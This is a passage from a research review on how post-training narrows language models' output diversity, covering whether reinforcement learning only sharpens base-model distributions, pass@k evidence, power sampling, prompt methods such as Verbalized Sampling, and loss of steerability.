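The prompts may also have hidden some effects of training, including any narrowing. Ettinger and colleagues used simple prompt templates designed for each RL-Zero domain, and their mathematics run improved sharply on competition problems within the first couple of hundred steps. But Karouzos and colleagues saw only a small gain on GSM8K and almost none on geometry. A different prompt format may not have brought out everything the model had learned.

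Short training is another possible reason for the high retention. Ettinger and colleagues compare their mathematics run with DAPO, an earlier project that used about ten times as many steps. They also report using only 13,300 prompts, whereas Karouzos and colleagues report about 105,000 for each RL-Zero run. But Cui and colleagues found that most of the fall in entropy came within the first 200 steps, so even a short run should show some narrowing if the same process occurs.

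The longer runs don't show a delayed collapse either. On the eight tasks outside mathematics, factual questions and programming, the longer mathematics run produced outputs as varied as those of the shorter one, and the longer programming run produced more varied outputs than the shorter one.

Ettinger and colleagues set the upper clipping limit slightly above the lower one, which may have helped preserve variety. Raising the upper limit kept entropy much higher in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The RL-Zero results therefore show that one form of reinforcement learning can preserve most of a base model's variety on many tasks, but not that every form does.

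### What a decisive experiment would vary

Olmo 3's developers designed its training to produce good models, so many things differed between the lines. Karouzos and colleagues say that data composition varies with the stage at which collapse occurs, which is more cautious than saying that it causes the shift. They studied one model family at one size, and no line repeated the same stages in a different order.

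A cleaner experiment would fine-tune copies of the same base model on identical prompts and vary only the source of the answers. One copy could be trained on answers from a single model, another on answers from ten unrelated models, and a third on answers from people, with the number of answers per prompt held fixed. If the narrow-data explanation is right, the copy trained on a single model's answers should lose the most variety. If all three lose the same amount, the fine-tuning method or the prompts would be a better explanation.

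Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the last part of Olmo 3's base training, so some narrowing may have occurred before the first checkpoint in the comparison. A base model trained without such data would be a better starting point.

Researchers could separate the effect of DPO from that of its data by training one copy of a model on the preferred answers with SFT and another on the full preference pairs with DPO. Ettinger and colleagues have already done this to compare performance. Further SFT lowered a development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. Measuring the variety of those two models' outputs would show whether training against the rejected answers narrows them more than training on the preferred answers alone.

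They also trained a version that went directly from SFT to reinforcement learning, without DPO. Comparing its variety with that of the full sequence would help show whether RLVR's effect depends on what DPO has already removed.

The reinforcement learning runs should differ in their KL penalty and in whether the reward is graded or binary. Researchers already train with a range of penalties. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1 for the RLVR stage of an earlier 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) includes a KL penalty when training directly from base models, and *Echo Chamber* (2025) uses coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. If every run had the same number of steps, the comparison would test whether self-reinforcing updates narrow the choice among equally rewarded answers, and how strong a penalty is needed to prevent this.

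Each condition would need several random seeds, because the answer a model converges on can depend on chance alone. The researchers would also have to compare models of similar quality, so that a model doesn't appear varied merely because it makes more mistakes. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the 7-billion-parameter results extend to larger models. Only the developers of the strongest commercial models have the intermediate checkpoints needed to check those models.

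## Whether post-training only sharpens the base model

A common view is that the answers that survive post-training are the ones that were already most likely under the base model. *Scalable Power Sampling*, by Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, describes growing evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by sharpening the base model's distribution rather than adding capabilities.

Sharpening keeps answers in the same order of probability, so the base model's most likely answer should remain the most likely. West and Potts's random-number results fit this pattern, since 7 was the most common answer both before and after post-training. The results from GX-Chen and colleagues' task of choosing 1 or 2 fit it less well. The original model leaned towards 1, but a few training runs produced models that always answered 2.

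A weaker claim is that post-training only selects among answers the base model could already produce, even if their ranking changes. Researchers often discuss the two claims together, but a model can satisfy the weaker one and violate the stricter one. Suppose a base model gives a certain wrong answer to a problem 30% of the time and the right answer 5% of the time. RLVR with a small KL penalty is meant to filter out the wrong answers, which would move the right one to first place without adding any new answers.

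### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

Sharpening each next token is different from sharpening whole answers. Suppose a reply opens with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. A leads to six equally likely answers, each with a probability of 10%, while B leads to only one, with a probability of 40%.

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the next-token probabilities and rescales them. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so A's share rises to 69%. Squaring the whole-answer probabilities instead gives 0.01 for each of A's six answers and 0.16 for B's answer. These seven values add up to 0.22, so B's share rises to 73%.

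| | Opening A | Each of A's six answers | B's only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Next-token probabilities squared | 69% | 11.5% | 31% |
| Whole-answer probabilities squared | 27% | 4.5% | 73% |

In this example, lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer less common. At a temperature near zero, the model would always start with A and never give that answer.

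Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two operations differ in general. With α as the power, the weights they give to a next token are:

Low temperature: (Σ p(y))^α

Whole-answer sharpening: Σ p(y)^α

Both sums run over every answer y that begins with the text so far followed by that token. Low temperature adds up the answers' probabilities before raising the total to a power, so it favours tokens that lead to many unlikely answers. Whole-answer sharpening favours tokens that lead to a few very likely answers, which Karan and Du argue is useful in reasoning, where a step that looks good can leave the model with only poor ways to continue.

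The typicality exponent γ also applies to whole answers, so a post-trained model could differ from its base model at every temperature and still be a sharpened version of it.

### How small changes per token add up

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowing with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step. If H is the entropy of an answer of N tokens, the branching factor is:

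B = exp(H/N)

If the branching factor is B, the effective number of N-token answers is B^N, so small differences per token become very large over a paragraph. Reducing B by a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.2, cuts the effective number of 50-token answers from about 640 million to about 9,000.

Yang and colleagues drew 50 samples per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to news and stories. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the post-trained versions. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where post-training could reduce the factor from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected branching more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

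Branching also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the model's own text with random tokens, branching jumped and then fell again as the model continued. Some narrowing within a long reply would therefore occur even without post-training.

On story writing, SFT reduced branching by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17.

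A branching factor of 2.17 still allows about 10¹⁷ continuations of 50 tokens, compared with about 10³⁰ at 4.05. Gwern's objection to next-token entropy also applies to this measure. Most of those continuations may differ mainly in wording, so the branching factor doesn't show whether the range of ideas has narrowed.

A lower branching factor also does not show that post-training left the ranking of answers unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested this indirectly by having the base model Llama-3-70B write replies. Whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller, post-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Branching fell, and most of the supplied words came early in the reply. The researchers suggest that post-training steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's continuations are already narrow.

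The experiment supports the idea that narrow paths exist in the base model. But a post-trained model wrote the openings that led to those paths, and the base model had given these openings a low probability. If post-training makes an unlikely opening the usual one, it changes how openings rank by probability, even if the model then continues much as its base model would.

Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice results give more support to the view that post-training only sharpens the base model. They tested models on science and engineering questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. At a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, Llama-3-70B scored 63.5% and its post-trained version 75.9%. Sharper sampling alone, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, almost closed the gap, with scores of 78.0% and 78.5%. With the same sharper sampling, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model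 still trailed its post-trained version by nine points, scoring 54% against 63%.

### Solving problems with many attempts

Much of the evidence about reasoning comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should beat its base model at any k, but if RLVR only concentrates probability on solutions the base model can already produce, that advantage should shrink as k grows.

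Suppose a base model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average accuracy rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics. It compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256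 steadily fell. Programming and visual tasks showed the same pattern, but most of those runs started from instruction-tuned models, so they are weaker evidence about base models.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution must pass a set of tests.

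The change in accuracy on individual problems looks like sharpening. On Minerva, training left more problems that the model solved almost every time, more that it never solved, and fewer in between. Sharpening would do this if the right answer was the base model's most likely answer on some problems and a rare one on others. But the self-reinforcing updates described earlier could have the same effect, because a problem gives GRPO no training signal when every attempt in the group fails.

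Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions. The solutions had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own most predictable solutions. This supports the stricter claim more directly than pass@k does, but they tested only two problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model.

Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not restore the lost solutions. This is consistent with training having changed the probabilities of whole solutions, which flattening each next-token distribution doesn't reverse. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left average accuracy about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. This result is harder to explain, because the penalty should keep a model closer to its starting point.

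A fixed limit on what the base model can do is also hard to define, because a language model normally gives every token some probability and would eventually produce any solution with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. If training raised a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, the weaker claim would still be literally true, but a user would reasonably call the ability new.

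### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening it without training should give similar results. Karan and Du tried this with power sampling, which aims to draw answers in proportion to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer, with α = 4.

Calculating that distribution exactly would require adding up the weights of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly revising a draft. The program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything from there. It then compares the two versions' base-model probabilities, each raised to the fourth power, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each version. The rewrite always replaces the draft if it scores better, and sometimes even if it scores worse. After ten of these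 steps, the program adds another block. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, they estimate that this method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows accuracy for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO version trained on a separate part of the mathematics dataset.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
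|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, lowering the temperature gave 67% of GRPO's improvement and power sampling gave 87%. Neither method used correct answers or any other reward, so much of the improvement must have been available in the base model's probabilities. Karan and Du also report large leads over GRPO for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That model had already been post-trained, and GRPO barely improved its mathematics and made its programming worse, so those leads are weak evidence about base models.

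Power sampling didn't reduce variety the way GRPO did. Its pass@k on MATH500 was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1, and at large k it matched the base model's. GRPO's solutions were also more tightly clustered among those to which the base model assigned the highest probability. GRPO must therefore have done more than raise the base model's probabilities to the fourth power. It might have sharpened the distribution further, or the training updates might have concentrated it in some other way.

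Later methods are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports speeds 7 to 40 times higher at comparable accuracy, and Ji and colleagues report a more than tenfold speed-up with performance that matches or beats GRPO's. In a conference presentation, Karan and Du cautioned that how far sharpening dominates can depend on the setting.

### Tokens borrowed from the trained model

Power sampling did less well in a test on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without any SFT, and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised average accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, power sampling gave only 18% of GRPO's improvement for this model, and 19% and 27% for two others.

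The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured improvement over a baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.6, whereas Karan and Du sampled their base model without lowering the temperature. Even when measured from the low-temperature row in Karan and Du's table, power sampling closes 61% of the remaining gap in mathematics, so the models or the training must also matter.

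The sampler may also have worked less well. Both teams divided the maximum length into 16 blocks and made ten revisions per block. The AIME test allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072, so its blocks were much longer, and Karan and Du warn that longer blocks need more revisions. The share of AIME attempts with no final answer rose from 12.2% under ordinary sampling to 22.4% under power sampling. It is therefore unclear whether sharpening itself failed or the sampler didn't reach the sharpened distribution.

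Zhang, Lu and colleagues then combined the two models. At each step, they used the trained model's most likely next token if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the combination recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
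| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's top token where the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's token where the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

A single opening word produced about a third of the improvement, which fits Yang and colleagues' account of stock openings. The trained model's later token choices added more, but the base model's top tokens at the same points helped much less, so sharpening each token separately can't explain the result.

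Whole-answer sharpening remains a possible explanation, because a sharpened model and its base model could differ on about 4% of tokens. In the example with openings A and B, squaring whole-answer probabilities changed the most likely first token from A to B. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) also found that the sharpened whole-answer distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few uncertain points.

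### Gains beyond the base model

The results with borrowed tokens also bear on whether RLVR adds anything the base model lacks. With 256 attempts per AIME problem, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. The corresponding figures for an 8-billion-parameter version were similar, at 68.3%, 66.8% and 72.5%.

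On their own, the trained models lost their advantage by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But their individual choices still helped a model that kept more of the base model's variety. A trained model's pass@k can therefore underestimate what the model learned from training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to problems with no correct attempts, which give RLVR nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a training sample of eight attempts has about a 0.8% chance of including a success. The paper proposes a curriculum that changes the training problems so that the model can learn from them, and claims this can extend reasoning beyond the base model's limit.

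Supervised fine-tuning can do more than sharpen the base model because its examples don't have to come from the model being trained. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tested. This result counts against the claim that all post-training only sharpens, even if RLVR does.

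All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Familiar metaphors

Writing has no correct answers, so researchers have to look at which ideas become more common. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training reveals and strengthens preferences learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the metaphors used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the comparisons that models usually choose for them. The fine-tuned model still used one comparison clearly more often than any other for every topic except hope.

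They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common, the share was only 1% to 12%. When it compared the topic to food, the model never adopted the comparison. After training on an example that called time a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors.

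Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their next experiment weakens that conclusion, because the model learned to use an implausible metaphor for time when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. The experiments therefore show that unfamiliar ideas need more repetition, and real fine-tuning data can contain thousands of examples that share a feature.

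They also found that some prompts made base models converge on favourite metaphors without any fine-tuning. This is better evidence that the preferences came from pretraining, because the fine-tuning examples can't have introduced them.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

For writing, the best evidence that post-training does more than sharpen the base model comes from stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports on 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo Think model. Each model received five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", a thousand times each. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%.

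Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in recent English novels and in the training data of OLMo 3. The table shows occurrences per million words for five of the eleven.

| Word | Generated stories | Recent novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
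| Mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |
| Baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

Sharpening the word frequencies of the pretraining fiction could not produce the results in the first column. "Mayor" is more than three times as common as "lighthouse" in that fiction, but "lighthouse" is about 15 times as common as "mayor" in the generated stories.

The words are more common in the post-training fiction, but still far too rare for imitation to explain the models' stories. Only about 3,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among the preferred answers in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that lighthouse keepers may be a safe choice if post-training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories. They leave this idea for future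 work.

The higher share in the DPO data doesn't show that raters preferred these stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted the words only in preferred answers, and DPO would favour those words only if they were rarer in the rejected answers. Qwen3 32B wrote most of the preferred answers in Olmo 3's DPO data, so the higher share may partly reflect that model's word choice.

A word's frequency in the pretraining data also differs from its probability in a base model's reply to a particular prompt. "Elias" could be rare in fiction overall but likely in a reply to a bare request for a story. Fortier and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that pretraining frequency alone could not predict which metaphors a model would converge on. A more direct test would be to have OLMo 3's base model write stories, with prompts that produce coherent replies, and count how many are set in lighthouses. If lighthouses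 were already the most common setting, the lighthouse stories would be evidence for sharpening after all.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found the word "light" in more than 40% of every model's poems. Other words were especially common in particular models' poems, such as "quiet", which appeared in 66% of those by GPT-OSS 20B. Sharpening could explain why models often use a word that is common in poetry generally. It less easily explains the differences between models, unless their base versions already differed in the same way.

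### How narrow base models already are

If post-training mostly sharpens the base model, the base model's variety limits how much can be recovered. In every pair tested in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the base model continued Reddit conversations with more variety in wording and meaning than its instruction-tuned counterpart. But base models may be less varied than the text they learned from.

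In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took openings of three to five tokens from the training data of three model families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They had the models continue these openings for two to four tokens and compared the continuations with those in the data.

A training corpus usually contains only one continuation of each opening, so the researchers couldn't measure variety separately for each opening. They used a measure related to the Vendi score that calculates the variety of openings and continuations together, then removes the part due to the openings. The table gives the results for 20,000 samples. Higher numbers mean more variety.

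| Source of continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Model, unmodified sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, top-p sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, most likely token each time | 219 | 176 | 179 |

With unmodified sampling, the models scored 8% to 12% lower than their training data. Restricting the samples with top-p widened the gap.

The measure treats similar openings as partly the same, so the scores also count differences between the continuations of different openings. This is why the last row has scores of 176 to 219, even though a model that always picks the most likely token gives exactly one continuation for each opening. If the last row represents a model with no variety for a given opening, unmodified sampling covers roughly two thirds to three quarters of the distance from that row to the training data. On that reading,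 the remaining gap is larger than 8% to 12% suggests.

Wu and Farnia's continuations are also much shorter than a story or an essay. A small loss of variety at each token could compound over a longer text, but the experiment doesn't test this. Some of the training data's additional variety may be noise, such as garbled web text, that a user wouldn't want a model to reproduce.

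## Whether the lost variety was worth keeping and can be recovered

Developers want some of the narrowing that post-training causes. Paul Christiano defended such narrowing in his comments on janus's post. In his example, a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model assigns it a probability of 80%. The model could match that estimate by answering "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, but Christiano thought it should answer "probably" every time.

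If the 80% estimate is accurate, a model that answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of such questions, whereas one that always answers "yes" is right on 80%. "Probably" also shows the user how uncertain the answer is, which a single sampled "yes" does not. Christiano noted that people who use base models usually lower the temperature or otherwise restrict sampling to get reasonable replies, and that this causes problems of its own.

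Christiano accepted that narrowing is undesirable in several cases. A user may want to pick a favourite from several completions, or take a majority vote over several chains of reasoning, and identical answers are useless for both. A model may also be too weak to express uncertainty by saying "probably" every time. Christiano expected text-davinci-002 to say "yes" every time, and thought that reading a model's confidence from its token probabilities would work only with the base model. Post-trained models are also worse at writing plausible continuations of a text, even when the prompt asks for one. Each model will happen to be better at some tasks, and researchers may want to study the base model for its own sake. He thought OpenAI should offer both base and post-trained models.

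The defence is weaker when many replies are equally good. A user who asks for one joke loses nothing if everyone else gets the same joke. Variety matters when that user asks again, or when many people rely on the same model. Raters who compare single answers can't see a lack of variety. Another commenter suggested showing raters three answers from each model at once when deciding how far training should move the model from its starting point.

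### How much of the loss is removal of errors

A model loses some variety when it stops making mistakes, and that variety is not worth recovering. Karouzos and colleagues measured this effect in Olmo 3 on six tasks with checkable answers. They compared the fall in embedding diversity among all sixteen answers with the fall among the correct ones. For example, if diversity fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones, half of the loss would remain when mistakes were excluded.

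| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83.4% |
| Mathematics (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The first figure warrants some caution because IFEval checks only whether an answer obeys formal constraints. A badly written answer can still pass, so some of the variety lost among passing answers may have come from poor writing.

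The last figure depends on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues also compared correct programs by structure instead of by embeddings. The Think model's solutions had an average distance of 0.53 on HumanEval, while those from the base and RL-Zero models had a distance of 0.89 on MBPP. Because the benchmarks differ, these numbers only suggest that the Think model's programs had become more alike in structure.

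Correct answers were fairly uniform even before post-training. About 8.5 of the base model's sixteen answers were correct, and these had an effective number of 1.7. The correct answers of the final Think and Instruct models had an effective number of 1.3 to 1.6 on most of the tasks. The true difference may be larger, because the measure can rise with the number of answers and the final models had more correct ones (about 15 of 16 on GSM8K).

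Karouzos and colleagues also cite a more favourable finding by Shypula and colleagues (2025), that preference-tuned models retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs. Both findings can be true. Suppose that, out of sixteen answers each, a base model gives four good ones, all different, and a tuned model gives fifteen good ones that fall into six groups of matching answers. The tuned model offers six distinct good answers to the base model's four, but two of its good answers picked at random are more likely to match.

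Majority voting, one of Christiano's exceptions, shows a practical disadvantage of losing variety. On GSM8K, voting over sixteen attempts improved the base model's score by 24% and the Think model's by 0.4%. The Think model had little room to improve because it was already right on 93% of single attempts, more than the base model achieved with voting. A fairer comparison is between two models that both scored about 49% on algebra. Voting improved the score by 15% for RL-Zero's mathematics model and by 7% for the Think model with its reasoning suppressed.

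Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to variety among correct answers. But a vote counts only final results, so it benefits from varied errors, not from different derivations of the same result. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over six values, each gets 10% and the right answer wins a vote over many samples. If its wrong answers are all the same, that answer wins with 60%. Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the models repeatedly gave the same misconception as their answer.

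Variety among attempts is more directly useful when a program can test each one. On HumanEval, the Instruct model solved fewer problems than the Think model on the first attempt (81.2% vs. 87.7%) but more within sixteen attempts (98.2% vs. 95.7%).

Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't separate useful variety from errors. A language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories' embedding diversity had fallen by 63%. Klypa and Cherednichenko's results with the TOFU loss suggest that the improvement didn't require most of this drop in diversity.

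### Asking for several answers at once

If changing the prompt brings variety back, post-training can't have erased it from the model. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, but that the typical reply depends on what the prompt requests. A request for one joke typically gets a familiar joke, while a request for five gets a list, and lists in the training text usually contain different items. When the prompt also asks for probabilities, they expect the typical reply to approximate the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

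The test used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. The table gives embedding diversity as a percentage, averaged across models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer, then another on each turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
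| The same, after step-by-step thinking | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for five answers with probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one. Asking for five answers without probabilities gave 66% of that gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes, so most of the gain came from asking for a list.

Human raters saw a larger benefit from the probabilities, at least for poems and stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of poems scored 1.90 with single requests, 2.07 with lists and 2.39 with Verbalized Sampling. The scores for stories were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. For jokes, lists accounted for almost all of the improvement.

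In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO, Verbalized Sampling raised the diversity of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, which is 66.8% of the base model's level. A model that writes five poems in one reply can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, as West and Potts's models did with random numbers. Some of the added variety may therefore come from avoiding repetition instead of sampling from a hidden distribution, so the model didn't necessarily recover two thirds of the base model's ideas.

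Requests to name a US state provide better evidence for a hidden distribution. Direct requests produced California 95% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave over ten trials, they found them close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Still, a model might give reasonable figures because it has learned which states people mention most, which doesn't mean it can sample from its original distribution.

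Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested whether the probabilities add anything to a list. They collected 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended prompts. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total, so it rises with both variety and quality.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all possible answers | 26.1% | 24.8% |
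| The same, with a probability for each | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Verbalized Sampling's prompt, changed to ask for all possible answers | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that Verbalized Sampling performs about the same as, or worse than, asking for a full list. They tested only two models and changed the original prompt, which asked for five answers, so their result doesn't refute the human ratings. But it does cast doubt on whether the method needs the probabilities.

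Lists also lower quality. In a larger test with 18 models, Liu and colleagues collected fifty answers per prompt. For a model chosen at random, switching from single answers to lists raised the average number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8 but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Quality fell further as each list went on. Zhang and colleagues also found that lists lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models, where thinking step by step before answering improved it.

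Prompts like these don't seem to recover all the lost variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" written by base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A language model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. Asking for several stories at once raised the post-trained models' entropy, but it stayed below the base models'. Matching the base models is a demanding target, since some of their variety comes from stories that wander off topic.

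Larger base models were more varied than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models were usually less varied. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from Verbalized Sampling as their smaller counterparts, perhaps because the larger models had more variety to recover.

### Temperature and reasoning traces

Raising the temperature has been less successful. In models that Springer and colleagues fine-tuned, higher temperatures made the stories worse and, beyond a certain point, no more varied. Yue and colleagues also failed to recover lost solutions this way. Temperature can still help when combined with other methods. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0.4 to 1.4 on two commercial models, and Verbalized Sampling gave a better balance of quality and diversity than single requests or plain lists.

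Another possibility is that reasoning before answering makes a model's answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each of the Think model's replies with an empty block of reasoning, so that it answered directly. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, but the final answers were generally no more varied. The largest exception was story writing, where diversity rose by 0.046, or about a seventh of the gap between the Think model and the base model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make stories follow a template.

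They conclude from this that changes at inference, when the model is generating text, can't solve the problem alone. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the reasoning format isn't the main cause. They didn't try asking for several answers at once, another change at inference, which recovered a good deal of variety in other models.

### How one-sided training makes a model harder to steer

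A narrow default would matter less if users could easily override it. Dierking and colleagues therefore distinguish default collapse, in which replies to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, in which the model no longer adopts another perspective when prompted to. A model could have the first problem without the second if, for example, it suggested recipes with meat by default but switched when it learned that the user was vegan.

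They tested whether training that causes the first problem also causes the second. The questions about everyday decisions described earlier cover six dimensions of cultural values, each with two opposing sides. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side, making twelve copies per model, and tested the copies throughout training.

The steering prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to answer by it. For individualism, the prompt could ask the model to prioritise personal autonomy even if this conflicted with its usual recommendation. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides. The researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the probabilities so that order wouldn't affect the result.

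All three models were highly steerable at first. As supervised fine-tuning continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whichever side the prompt requested, including on the held-back topics of work and family. DPO had the same effect on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. For a given number of training steps, a smaller β, meaning a weaker KL penalty, left the models less steerable. (Dierking and colleagues write the penalty's weight as 1/β, so in their notation steerability falls as β rises.)

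The models stayed steerable for longer when they answered in their own words than when they answered multiple-choice questions. Some models that no longer chose the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for that side in a written answer. This ability also declined with more training.

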